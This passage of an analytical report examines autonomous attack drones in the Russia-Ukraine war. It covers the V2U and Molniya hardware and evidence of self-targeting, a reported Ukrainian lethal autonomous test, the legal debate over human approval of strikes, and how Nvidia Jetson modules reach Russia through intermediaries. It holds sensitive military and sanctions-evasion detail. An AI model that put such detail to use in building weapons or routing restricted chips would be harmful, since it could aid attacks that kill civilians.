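The colours and apparent coordination may also have simpler explanations. Different colours would help a launch crew tell apart drones loaded with different routes. Long War Journal suggests that the V2Us could have communicated through their LTE (4G mobile) or Wi-Fi equipment. If Russia programmed several drones to circle at the same waypoint before attacking, they would look coordinated from the ground even without exchanging information.

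### Different versions with different radios

Ukrainian military intelligence and CSIS appear to conflict on whether an operator can control the V2U. In June 2025, the agency said the drone had an LTE modem and a mode that let a pilot fly it by video. Less than a year later, Bondar of CSIS wrote that intercepted V2Us lacked the parts an operator would need to control them.

According to her own report, V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had LTE modems, while those from October and November had no modem or other external communication system. So the two accounts describe different versions. The change probably came slightly before October. The OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists late-September press reports of V2Us flying without a communication link.

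In Mezha's *Enemy AI drone V2U now able to operate completely without communication*, Beskrestnov said that Ukrainians had found at least three V2Us without a modem. Earlier models carried the modem on top, under a cover. Finding three without one makes it unlikely that the modems broke off in crashes. Beskrestnov concluded that electronic warfare had nothing left to suppress in the drone's control or navigation.

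The old modem used a SIM card from a Ukrainian operator, so Ukraine could break the pilot's link by blocking the card or switching off nearby masts. This may be partly why Russia removed the modem.

The V2U at first had no radio, but by February 2026 Beskrestnov had photographed one with a Chinese mesh modem, which lets each drone relay signals for the others. Militarnyi writes that Russia uses mesh networks to control drones in real time and has put similar modems on several other types of drone.

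| Date | Communication equipment | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| June–July 2025 | LTE modem, with a piloted mode | Military intelligence; Bondar |
| September–November 2025 | None on at least some drones | Beskrestnov in Mezha; Bondar |
| February 2026 | Mesh modem on at least one drone | Beskrestnov in Militarnyi |

Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) still describes the V2U as having a two-way LTE link, but this may repeat the 2025 findings. Russia could also be flying several versions at the same time.

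The new modem makes Bondar's description of "a clear transition toward fully autonomous operation" less convincing. If the version without a radio had worked well in every respect, Russia would have had less reason to add one again. An operator might want to see what the drone hits, correct its mistakes or redirect it. The developers might also want the video to improve the software, because a drone without a radio sends nothing back before it explodes.

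Russia can also collect footage with a scouting version of the drone. Hubina (2025) reports in *New AI-powered reconnaissance drone spotted on battlefield* that this version appeared on all fronts in August 2025. It lands by parachute after its mission, so the Russians can copy the recordings from its drive. According to Bondar, extra batteries replace the warhead, and recovered software suggests that a courier version is also under development.

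No count of V2U launches in 2026 appears to be public, so it's unclear whether Russia still flies 30 to 50 a day. Beskrestnov's remark about the larger drives suggests Ukraine was still recovering new examples that year. The V2U flies at only 60 km/h, an obvious drawback for an attack drone. Ukrainian interceptor drones were already shooting V2Us down in June 2025, and Beskrestnov said Russia had begun training the V2Us to dodge.

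### Does the V2U select its own targets?

If a V2U has no modem, nobody can approve a target after launch, but that doesn't mean the drone selects its own. It could fly to the coordinates of a warehouse that a person had picked the day before and dive into it. That would not count as self-targeting under the American directive, since a person chose the particular warehouse.

The Jetson Orin makes this explanation less likely. Molfar says that a much simpler board can handle visual navigation and terminal guidance, and that modules like the Orin are useful for finding and classifying targets. A designer who only wanted to hit known coordinates could have used a cheaper board. But the Orin is not proof, because engineers often choose a powerful board to make software easier to write, and a drone that also collects training footage has other uses for it.

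The software is stronger evidence. Bondar reports that the V2U runs a trained YOLOv5 network, though she adds that it recognises things by contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification". That is a strange description of YOLOv5, which was designed to sort objects into classes. Beskrestnov said he had seen class names such as tank, car, railway and locomotive in data from downed Russian drones, though most of the data was encrypted. RT's quotation doesn't make clear whether these names came from V2Us or from newer Molniya drones. Even a full list of classes wouldn't show whether the drone attacks what it recognises or just draws a box around it for a pilot.

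The best-known attack took place in May 2025 in Velykyi Burluk, a village in the Kharkiv region. Beskrestnov reported that seven V2Us detected vehicles near a branch of the parcel company Nova Poshta and people at a nearby market, formed a circle and then attacked. Bondar writes that the drones deviated from a planned mission after detecting the crowd, and takes this as a sign that they selected targets autonomously and made decisions as a group.

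The incident doesn't show who chose the target. An observer on the ground can see seven drones circling but not the mission Russia had planned for them. The attack also came before the modems disappeared. V2Us from the following two months could still be flown by a pilot over LTE, so a Russian operator may have chosen the market. The OECD entry counts a market attack as harm caused by an AI system, but it draws on press reports and adds no evidence about who chose the target.

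If the drones did choose by themselves, then according to Long War Journal, either the software couldn't reliably tell civilian targets from military ones, or Russia had programmed it to treat civilian vehicles as legitimate targets because Ukrainian troops often drive them. Beskrestnov's later interview fits the second explanation better. He said Russian networks had learned what a Nova Poshta looks like, which would mean somebody deliberately labelled pictures of one. But he gave that interview more than a year after the attack.

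Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* is more cautious about the technology. It considers recognising armoured vehicles and howitzers very achievable, because they look unlike almost anything else a drone is likely to see. The civilian vehicles that both armies use are harder to identify, so a V2U may be fairly good at finding a tank in a field but still unable to tell a van carrying military supplies from one in civilian use.

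Much of the evidence also comes from one man, Beskrestnov, who is the source for the launch rate, the drones without modems, the purpose of the wing colours, the attack in Velykyi Burluk and the mesh modem. Bondar cites his Telegram channel among her sources, so CSIS and the Ukrainian press are not fully independent of each other. Beskrestnov has handled the wreckage himself, so his reports on hardware are fairly reliable. His accounts of what a drone "decided" are interpretations, and as an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister he has reason to stress the threat from a technology in which he thinks Russia is ahead.

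The version without a modem probably chose its own targets, at least on some flights. It had a computer and software suited to finding vehicles, and nobody could send it instructions after launch. Its 60 km range would also be of little use if it could only hit fixed coordinates, because many of the most valuable targets behind the front move. The evidence is much weaker for the versions with a modem, which may search for targets by themselves but could leave the choice to a pilot. CSIS says only that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system.

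Better evidence came from another drone, the Molniya. On July 1, 2026, RBC-Ukraine reported that a Molniya carrying only a camera and a computer, with no control antenna, had struck an important Ukrainian site. Beskrestnov said he had seen the same arrangement on the V2U. He believes Russia had used the V2U to train the neural network.

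## Chasiv Yar and Zaporizhzhia: drones reported to have chosen their own targets

In the summer of 2026, two press reports described drones that killed people after choosing their own targets. One report, about a Ukrainian test against Russian soldiers in 2024, is based on the account of a man who makes such drones. The other covers Russian attacks on Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, where investigators recovered several drones and read files from an onboard computer.

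### Ten quadcopters near Chasiv Yar

According to dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians*, the Ukrainian military sent ten quadcopters towards Russian lines near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, two towns in the Donetsk region. The drones were to fly 3 to 5 km in about ten minutes and then switch to "Terminator mode", in which an AI model would search a set area for targets and attack what it found. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, chief executive of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, disclosed the test at a press event at Ukraine's embassy in London, and New Scientist published the story on June 10, 2026.

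Kokhanovskyy said there was "no connection to the drone at all" and no video during the attack, and that "everything it sees will be killed", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Crews later flew piloted drones over the area and concluded that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

Retellings differ on how many soldiers died. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports two and dev.ua reports several. Kokhanovskyy's own count leaves most of the drones unaccounted for. If a single drone hit each soldier and another hit the truck, the other seven hit nothing that the crews could find. They may have crashed, run out of battery or attacked a bush. The crews also had to infer the cause from the damage, and artillery and piloted drones were destroying trucks in the same sector.

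The date is also uncertain. Most accounts put the test in mid-2024, but SOFX's *Ukraine’s AI-Powered ‘Terminator’ Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026) places it during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. Ukraine's large counteroffensive was in 2023, and by mid-2024 Russia was the attacker at Chasiv Yar. Either the test happened a year earlier than in most accounts, or "counteroffensive" refers to a local counterattack.

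Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, finds other parts of the story odd in *Autonomous Lethal Drones*. He notes that a weapons test normally collects data, while this one had no video feed and no observer. He adds that drones with a harmless payload could have demonstrated the same navigation and targeting without the legal risk. These points justify some doubt, but not much, because Ukraine tests many weapons in combat and a video transmitter might not have worked through Russian jamming anyway.

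Kokhanovskyy has a commercial reason to tell the story. He wants Ukraine to relax its rules, and he is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones that needs a person only at the last step, according to Small Wars Journal. He also told New Scientist that existing restrictions had stopped the Terminator project. But as a defence supplier, he took a risk by announcing the test at his own government's embassy, since the government officially has no such weapons.

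The test itself is plausible because, as dev.ua notes, reports from 2023 had already described Ukrainian drones that found and attacked vehicles without human help. The deaths are much less certain. According to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, Kokhanovskyy's statements were still the only evidence in August 2026 of soldiers killed this way. UNITED24 Media is a Ukrainian government project, so it had little reason to play down a Ukrainian success, though it may have wanted to distance itself from this one.

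### What Ukraine's rules forbid

Kyiv has not confirmed the test. Its official position is that it fields no systems that select and engage targets without human involvement, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). Reuters' *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (2026) reports that Ukraine keeps a "human in the loop" on combat decisions, meaning a person has to approve them.

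The exact wording of the rule doesn't appear to be public, and descriptions of it conflict. UNITED24 Media writes that the defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires humans to verify targets in the final stage. The same article says that Ukraine has no official policy on autonomous weapons, which is consistent with CSIS's finding that Ukrainian law doesn't define them. Small Wars Journal describes a ban on using AI in the final stage of an interception. Taken literally, that ban would outlaw the TFL-1, which Ukrainian brigades buy openly. According to dev.ua, the ban covers using AI in the final stage against enemy personnel.

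The version in dev.ua fits Ukraine's behaviour best, if it covers software that chooses people but not software that follows a person or vehicle the pilot has marked. That rule would allow drones to choose vehicles or buildings by themselves. All these descriptions date from 2026, so it isn't clear whether the same rule applied when the ten quadcopters flew. The rule may also change. Tom's Hardware reported that other officials at the London event said the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies.

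International law applies regardless of what Ukraine's own rules permit. Sari assumes the reports are accurate and first considers where the drones were used. Large stretches of the front have practically no civilians left. If the operators confirmed this about the area before launch, they had already distinguished soldiers from civilians, and the drones didn't need to. Sari concludes that the drones would then have been less autonomous than the reports suggest. They would still count as autonomous under the American directive.

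Even where there are no civilians, soldiers who are badly wounded or trying to surrender are protected, and nobody can know at launch who will be in that condition ten minutes later. Sari writes that the drones therefore had to recognise such people themselves. If they couldn't, their use may have broken the duty to verify targets, and perhaps also the ban on fighting in a way that leaves no survivors. The drones also had to avoid attacks that would do excessive damage to civilian property. If "everything it sees will be killed" was an accurate description of the software, it could neither recognise protected soldiers nor avoid such attacks.

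### Molniya drones over Zaporizhzhia

Ukraine says that Russia has tested self-targeting drones on Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. The drone was the Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing model that Russia had previously flown mainly with pilots. Local air defence officials told The New York Times that the test drones targeted fuel pumps and propane tanks at petrol stations, and military recruitment centres (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*). It is unclear why Russia chose these targets, but petrol stations have a recognisable layout and don't move, which would make them convenient for a test.

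On July 6, a group of about six drones approached the city. One was heading for a petrol station but failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The Insider names the three dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

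Ukrainian investigators base their conclusion that no pilot was involved on several findings, and outsiders have been able to check only some of them:

| Finding | Who reported it | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| A camera but no antenna | Ukrainian investigators | Reporters saw debris from two drones of this kind |
| No radio signals from the group | Ukrainian air defence | None published |
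| A Jetson Orin computer | Ukrainian investigators | Reporters photographed the modules in two drones, and Nvidia identified them |
| Unencrypted images of the terrain | Ukrainian officials | None published |
| Code listing types of target | Ukrainian officials | None published |
| A particular petrol station as the destination | Ukrainian officials and drone experts | None published |

Together, the missing antennas and the radio silence suggest that the drones were not controlled by radio. A drone that sends video to a pilot has to transmit, so Ukrainian receivers should have picked up a signal. A drone that only receives commands can stay silent, but it needs an antenna. Antennas can break off in a crash, but that is unlikely to have happened to several drones, some of which failed to explode and stayed largely intact. A fibre-optic cable would also explain both findings, but it would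 leave a spool and a long trail of fibre, which investigators who regularly see such drones would be unlikely to miss.

So the drones probably had no pilot during the attack. As with the V2U, this doesn't show that they chose their own targets, since they could have been flying to stored coordinates. The terrain images don't show it either, because a drone with a fixed aim point would also need them to navigate.

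Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Kramer that the Nvidia module "is the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. But the module is one of the weaker pieces of evidence, as it was for the V2U, because a drone could use it for navigation alone.

The code is much stronger evidence, if the officials described it correctly. They say it showed which types of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. On a piloted drone, such a list might only be used to draw boxes around objects on the pilot's screen, but a drone without a radio has no pilot to see them. Recording video for later is of little use on a drone that blows itself up, so the only obvious reason for it to recognise a propane tank is to steer towards it.

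Investigators could read the files, which is unusual. Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who has examined many downed Russian drones, found most of their data encrypted. Perhaps the developers hadn't bothered to protect an experimental version. A foreign laboratory should be able to check the unencrypted files easily, but Ukraine doesn't appear to have publicly given one a copy.

There is also some doubt about which drone the files came from. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that The New York Times's article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The Insider writes that the Jetson computers came from other drones. Ukrainian officials, however, told Kramer that they had read the computer from the July 6 attack. These accounts can all be true if the computer came from another drone in the same group of six. The evidence about the fatal drone would then be indirect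 but still fairly good, because that drone flew with the others and also sent no signals.

Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, gave Kramer the least dramatic description, "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". Training on computer-generated scenes would explain how the developers got enough pictures of propane tanks from a drone's point of view. It would also make mistakes more likely in a real city, where light, dirt and clutter differ from the simulation. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, compared the situation to a "Terminator" film, though he and Kushnikov may be describing the same software.

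### The petrol station and the propane tanks

According to the Ukrainian account, people in Russia chose the petrol station before launch. Once close, the drone was to pick the exact object to hit, most likely the propane tanks, judging from the code. The drone hit the wall first, and if the apartment building blocked its view of the station, it may not have selected an object yet.

Whether this counts as self-targeting depends on how precisely a human has to specify the target. Nobody approved the tanks, so the drone selected its own target in the ordinary sense. But the tanks and pumps of one particular station are arguably a "specific target group" under the American directive, which would make the drone semi-autonomous. Choosing the tanks would then be more like choosing where on a truck to strike. The quadcopters near Chasiv Yar are a clearer case of self-targeting, because nobody had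 chosen the soldiers or the truck in any sense.

The three deaths are also little evidence of how well the software recognises objects. Nothing suggests that it mistook a person for a propane tank. The drone failed to get past a building, which can happen to any drone that navigates badly. Having a human approve the tanks from a photograph before launch would not have prevented the crash. A pilot with live video might have seen the wall and turned away, or might have lost the picture behind the building, as pilots often do. Humans made the decision to send explosives to a petrol station beside an apartment building, which put civilians in danger.

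Bondar called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. She had earlier interpreted the V2U attack on the market in Velykyi Burluk as autonomous too, but The Insider writes that nobody had reported deaths from previous tests. Her description is therefore reasonable, though earlier cases may have gone undocumented because people who find the fragments of an exploded drone rarely learn how it chose its target.

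There is no public count of how many test drones Russia launched, how many reached their destination or how many hit the type of object in their code.

### Ukrainian tests in Crimea

Mykhailo Fedorov, who had just lost his post as Ukraine's defence minister, said at the end of July 2026 that Ukraine had also tested a drone that chooses targets with no radio connection to a pilot. Kramer (2026) reported in *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* that the drone had carried out strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea but was not in mass production. According to Meduza, nobody has reported deaths from these tests.

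Fedorov was in a position to know, and his admission is more credible because it fits poorly with Kyiv's official line. But he also had a personal interest in the weapon, which he named among the technologies he might work on if he moved to a private company. According to razomua.media, he had told The New York Times while he was minister that "autonomous weapons are the new nuclear weapons".

His account leaves out what the drones struck, how many flew and how much people had decided in advance. If operators chose the airfield and the drones only picked which aircraft to hit there, the strikes resembled the ones on Zaporizhzhia and would be compatible with a Ukrainian ban that covers only attacks on people. If the drones roamed an area and attacked whatever they recognised, the ministry either made an exception to its rule or interpreted it very loosely.

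There is much less public physical evidence for the Crimean strikes than for the Russian ones. Russia presumably has some of the wreckage, but it would be no more impartial a source on those strikes than Ukraine is on Zaporizhzhia.

### The argument over human approval

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the laws of war, is the best-known opponent of letting drones choose their own targets. Its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the UN Security Council in November that no weapon should put the fighting "beyond the limits of human control" (*ICRC president*, 2026). The ICRC's *AI will not set its own limits in warfare. States must* (2026) asks governments to write the rules themselves, but UN talks have so far failed to produce them.

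The objection follows from the law, under which the legality of an attack depends on whether the particular person targeted is a fighter, whether he is surrendering and whether the explosion would do too much harm to others. These facts can change between launch and impact, so approval before take-off can't cover them. Kramer reports that opponents fear autonomous weapons will leave robots to interpret the law. Someone also has to answer for mistakes. In the Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026), Burak Oktenli argues that when engineers design the system, they fix the point at which a human decides. If the design has no such point, a commander can't find one afterwards.

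Some opponents object to a machine choosing whom to kill, even if it never makes a mistake. One academic called the 2024 test a theft of human dignity, according to Tom's Hardware.

Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, doubts that human approval is worth much in practice. He told UNITED24 Media that operators are pressured to defer to the software, which is faster and carries more authority, and that an operator who correctly disagrees with it gains nothing. This is plausible, but Hoskins gave no figures on how often operators overrule the software. If he is right, giving operators more time and information would be as reasonable a response as removing them.

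Other experts think that weapons should one day be required to have AI. According to Kramer, they reason that an artillery shell or unguided bomb cannot detect what it is about to hit, whereas a weapon with a camera can check first. This argument is convincing when the alternative is a shell, but much less so when it is a piloted drone, because the pilot can see the target too. Drones have taken over much of artillery's work in Ukraine, so a self-targeting drone will often replace a piloted one.

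Russia similarly claims in the UN talks that well-designed autonomous weapons can be more precise and don't suffer from fatigue or stress. Gerald Mako rejects this in the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026), citing the record of Russian drones in Ukraine. Short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, and total casualties were 120 percent higher than in 2024. Some Russian pilots deliberately hunt civilians, even with fibre-optic drones that they fully control until impact.

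Mako's evidence is damning for Russia but doesn't settle the question about software, because people aimed most of these drones. It is also a problem for the ICRC's side of the argument, because requiring a human to approve each strike protects civilians only if that human wants to spare them. Software that really attacked only soldiers would be better than a pilot who hunts people for sport, but an army that tolerates such pilots is unlikely to install it.

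Ukraine argues mainly that it needs these drones. Roman Svitan, a Ukrainian military expert, said in Komersant Ukrainian's *Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets* that at long range, the horizon or jamming often prevents an operator from seeing the target. A serviceman quoted in the same article said that unmanned technology had helped offset Russia's advantage in troop numbers. Russia has also formed a unit called Rubicon to hunt drone pilots, and in RBC-Ukraine's *AI will remove drone operators from battlefield*, Fedorov described autonomy as a way to get pilots off the front line.

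This argument is strong for onboard autonomy in general but weaker for self-targeting. Terminal guidance already lets a drone continue towards a target its pilot has marked after the link is lost. Fedorov's own first step was remote control from any city in the country, which protects pilots while keeping them in the decision. Self-targeting adds most when the link fails before anyone can see the target and the target may have moved since the last reconnaissance flight. It may also help against fast drones in the air. Danylo Tsvok, head of the defence ministry's AI centre, told Reuters that AI systems could eventually outpace humans, who would then slow decisions down.

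Russia can also argue from necessity, since its pilots are prime targets too and Ukraine jams their drones. The laws of war bind a defending country in the same way as its attacker, so if jamming justified self-targeting drones over Crimea, it would also justify them over Zaporizhzhia. The two cases differ in what the drones were sent to hit.

### What data would decide

Total casualties can't show whether software or pilots make more mistakes. UN monitors counted 437 civilians killed in Ukraine in July 2026, the highest toll since May 2022, and drones caused more than a quarter of the casualties, according to JURIST's *UN humanitarian chief warns increased drone use against civilians* (2026). The three deaths at the Zaporizhzhia petrol station were 0.7 percent of those killed, but self-targeting drones also made up a tiny share of flights, and nobody has published the exact figure.

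A fair comparison needs the share of each method's strikes that hit civilians, measured in similar places, because that share depends heavily on how many soldiers and civilians are present. Suppose that software recognises 70 percent of soldiers and mistakes 5 percent of civilians for soldiers. On a stretch of front with 95 soldiers and 5 civilians, it would select on average about 67 soldiers and 0.25 civilians, so fewer than 1 in 200 of its targets would be civilians. In a town with 5 soldiers and 95 civilians, it would select on average 3.5 soldiers and 4.75 civilians, so more than half of its targets would be civilians.

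Measuring a low error rate also takes many strikes. If the 2024 test really produced three hits and no mistakes, the true error rate could still have been as high as 63 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent would take about 300 strikes in a row without an error.

Ukraine could collect much of this evidence without letting the software attack anyone. It could run the software on recordings of piloted missions and compare the objects it would have struck with the pilots' choices and with what reconnaissance later found. This would show how often the pilots and the software each make mistakes that the other avoids. Missions on which operators see the software's suggestions would test Hoskins's claim by showing how often operators disagree with the software and whether they are right when they do.

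Judging a single strike requires records from the drone itself. Oktenli says a good record would show whether the sensors agreed, what probability the software assigned to its answer, what that answer was based on, when each step happened and whether the result wavered. An investigator could then check whether a drone had classified a shed as a propane tank with 51 percent confidence or 99 percent. Oktenli also warns that even a consistent record can't show that the software interpreted its surroundings correctly, because an enemy may have been feeding the sensors false information for weeks.

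When a drone without a radio explodes, it normally destroys such a record. Sending a few lines of data shortly before impact would preserve it, but the drone would need a transmitter, which Russia left off the Molniya, and the signal would have to get through the jamming that was the reason for making the drone autonomous. For now, investigators depend mostly on drones that fail to explode.

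## Nvidia Jetson: how a civilian computer reaches Russian weapons

The V2U and the Molniya both carried a Jetson Orin, a small computer that the American chip company Nvidia sells for robots, smart cameras and student projects. Ukrainians have also found Orins in a Shahed and in a cruise missile. Nvidia doesn't sell to Russia, so these computers must have reached Russia through intermediaries.

### Seven modules and their prices

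An Orin module holds a processor, a graphics chip and memory on one card. It plugs into a larger carrier board, which provides the sockets for a camera and a power cable. The smaller modules measure about 70 by 45 mm. Nvidia sells seven versions with the same architecture, so a developer can start on a cheap module and move the software to a faster one later. It also offers ready-trained models for tasks such as object detection.

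| Version | Advertised TOPS (sparse) | Dense TOPS | Power | List price in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orin Nano 4GB | 34 | 17 | 7–25 W | not listed |
| Orin Nano 8GB | 67 | 33 | 7–25 W | not listed |
| Orin NX 8GB | 117 | 58 | 10–40 W | $399 |
| Orin NX 16GB | 157 | 78 | 10–40 W | $599 |
| AGX Orin 32GB | 241 | about 120 | 15–60 W | $899 |
| AGX Orin 64GB | 275 | 138 | 15–60 W | $1,599 |

The seventh version, an industrial AGX, falls between the last two in speed. The advertised figures assume a "sparse" network, in which developers have set half the numbers to zero in a regular pattern so that the chip can skip them. An ordinary, dense network runs at about half the advertised speed. The prices come from Nvidia's launch announcement and apply to orders of at least 1,000. A later software update made the small modules faster, raising the NX 16GB from 50 to 78 dense TOPS, according to Nvidia.

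Press reports disagree widely about the price of the V2U's computer. iHLS's *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Use of Western Tech in Russian Attack UAV* calls it a $249 module, while DroneXL gives $1,500 to $2,000. But $249 is the price of a developer kit, which combines an Orin Nano with a carrier board, and the higher range fits the AGX. The Leetop board in the V2U takes the smaller Nano and NX modules, so $200 to $600 for the module is a better guess.

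### Four weapons, and who reported each find

| Weapon | Made public | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| V2U attack drone | June 9, 2025 | Ukrainian military intelligence |
| Shahed-136 with a camera | June 19, 2025 | Serhii Beskrestnov, radio specialist |
| S-71M cruise missile | August 12, 2026 | Ukrainian military intelligence |
| Molniya attack drone | August 24, 2026 | Investigators and air defence officials, in The New York Times |

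Ukraine's military intelligence agency, part of the defence ministry, runs a public database of parts from Russian weapons. The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU), a separate body responsible for domestic security, didn't announce either of the agency's two finds.

Besides the camera, Beskrestnov's Shahed carried an antenna that resists satellite jamming and a radio modem through which an operator could fly the drone from up to 150 km away, according to Litnarovych's *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia’s New AI‑Powered Shahed‑136 Drone*. Polkovnyk HSH, a Telegram channel with military ties, concluded that Iran had built the drone and that the Jetson was there for terminal guidance.

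A Ukrainian major general, Vladyslav Klochkov, soon gave a more dramatic account of a Shahed type called the MS001. In Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*, he calls it a "digital predator" that picks the most valuable target and strikes without external commands. TechSpot's *At least $108 million in Nvidia hardware has reached Russia* (2026) treats the drone shot down in June as an MS001. If that is right, the MS001 had a radio link for a pilot, and Klochkov's parts list includes a modem. Klochkov also wanted Ukraine to buy new weapons faster, and neither account suggests that anyone had examined the drone's software. The hardware supports terminal guidance, but the claims that the drone picks the most valuable target and needs no external commands are Klochkov's interpretation.

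The S-71M Monokhrom is a missile for Russia's Su-57 fighter and S-70 combat drone, with a range of 300 km and a 250 kg warhead. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile* identifies its Jetson module as an Orin NX 16GB from a marking on the chip. Military intelligence said only that the part "may indicate" the use of AI, according to ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia's New Monokhrom Missile* (2026). HotHardware describes automatic target detection through a Chinese Honpho camera, but ArmyInform attributes that camera to the Geran-4, a jet-powered drone, in an announcement that seems to mix parts from several weapons. Without a confirmed camera, the Jetson's role in the missile is unclear.

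The evidence for a Jetson Orin in the Molniya drone is stronger. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* described the module only as a possibility, but Nvidia later confirmed it from photographs.

Russia also used Jetsons that predate the Orin. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts* describes one that processed images and tracked objects in the Lancet-3. Jackson (2026), in *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles*, searched the military intelligence database for Nvidia and found nine records out of 6,377, covering weapons from Zala reconnaissance drones to the S-71M. Jackson, an American lawyer, points out that these are records rather than weapons, and one record may stand for a single drone or for thousands.

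### Chinese boards and one-time sellers

The United States has restricted chip exports to Russia since early 2022 and has blacklisted hundreds of Russian buyers, according to TechSpot's *Russia field-testing new AI drone powered by Nvidia*. Nvidia ended its direct sales to Russia in March 2022. The Orin NX 16GB came out a year later, according to OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile*, so the one in the S-71M can't have come from stock Russia bought before the sales ended.

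These rules depend on the destination. In most other countries anyone can buy an Orin, because US rules don't typically bar the sale of low-power modules to start-ups, laboratories and hobbyists. The same is true in China, at least for older models. TweakTown's *Scientists are now using cheap NVIDIA chips to control hypersonic weapons* reported that Chinese researchers had used a Jetson TX2i to regulate the fuel of a hypersonic engine, and that US restrictions on China didn't cover the module. A Chinese dealer who sends an Orin on to Russia breaks US rules, but the US government has to identify the dealer before it can enforce them.

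Carrier boards make that harder. A company like Leetop can buy modules, fit them to its own boards and sell the result as a Chinese minicomputer. Jackson notes that the firm that designs a chip and the firm that sells the finished device to a military buyer often have no relationship. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone* reports that military intelligence has named some of the V2U's suppliers, including the Russian company Khimevraziya and the Chinese companies Shenzhen Hi-Link Electronic and Wavetel Technology. The list gives investigators a lead but doesn't prove that any of these companies handled the Nvidia part.

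TechSpot reports that the Finnish broadcaster Yle examined customs records from February 2022 onwards and found at least $108 million of Nvidia goods sold to Russia by more than 300 sellers, in countries including China, Thailand, Serbia, the United Arab Emirates and Finland. Most of the sellers appear in the records only once, and nearly 80 have been on US or EU sanctions lists. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips*, one Finnish company supplied Nvidia chips to Mayak, a sanctioned firm in St Petersburg, and Finnish authorities have charged the supplier's chief executive with violating sanctions.

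The $108 million covers Nvidia products of every kind, and averages about $23 million a year. If Russia flew 30 to 50 V2Us a day, it needed 11,000 to 18,000 modules a year for that drone alone, which would cost $4 million to $11 million at the list prices of the two NX versions. That would be a surprisingly large share of the recorded trade. Either Russia didn't keep up that pace, or many modules were imported under other names.

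The records are incomplete. TechSpot also describes an Indian pharmaceutical company that shipped 1,111 Dell servers to Russia in five months of 2024, most of them containing Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. The servers were worth about $300 million, nearly three times Yle's total, and the exports were legal under Indian law.

In July 2025 Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that Orins are consumer-grade and "not available in Russia", and that it would cut off any distributor that broke export controls. After the S-71M find, the company said much the same but added that used Jetsons are available through many resellers and that "we cannot track products after they are sold".

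The missile's module, though, was more likely sold new than second-hand. HotHardware dates its processor to October 2025 and TechSpot to March 2025. Even on the earlier date, somebody had only 17 months to sell the module, ship it to Russia, build it into a missile and launch it before Ukraine announced the find. If the module was new, Nvidia may be able to identify the distributor that received the batch, even if it can't trace the module further. The company didn't answer when Yle asked how it keeps its products out of Russia.

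### An eighth of the American threshold

The US controls on data-centre chips work differently, because they depend on speed. The Commerce Department's rules of October 2023 use a score called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = dense TOPS × bits per number

The length of the numbers matters because a chip can do more operations per second on shorter ones. A chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to China and a number of other countries. The rules also cover some data-centre chips that score 1,600 or more, but that lower limit doesn't apply to products like the Jetson, which Nvidia markets for other uses.

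The Orin NX 16GB performs 78 trillion dense operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its score is 78 × 8 = 624, or 13 percent of the threshold. The fastest Orin, the AGX 64GB, scores 138 × 8 = 1,104, or 23 percent, and the Nano 4GB scores 136. These scores use dense operations, as the rules require; using the advertised sparse speeds would double them. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second and scores about 16,000, roughly 25 times as much as the Orin NX in the missile.

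But the margin is shrinking fast. Nvidia's *Back to School* page offers students the successor, the Jetson Thor, and lists it at 2,070 trillion sparse operations a second on 4-bit numbers. Halving that for dense operations gives 1,035, and multiplying by the 4-bit length gives 4,140, or 86 percent of the threshold. The next generation of this robot computer could exceed the limit, which the Commerce Department wrote for data centres.

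Restrictions on exports to Russia cover even slow chips, so the score matters only for the countries the modules pass through on the way there. A lower threshold would require a dealer in China to apply for a licence before stocking the module.

### What a tighter rule would catch

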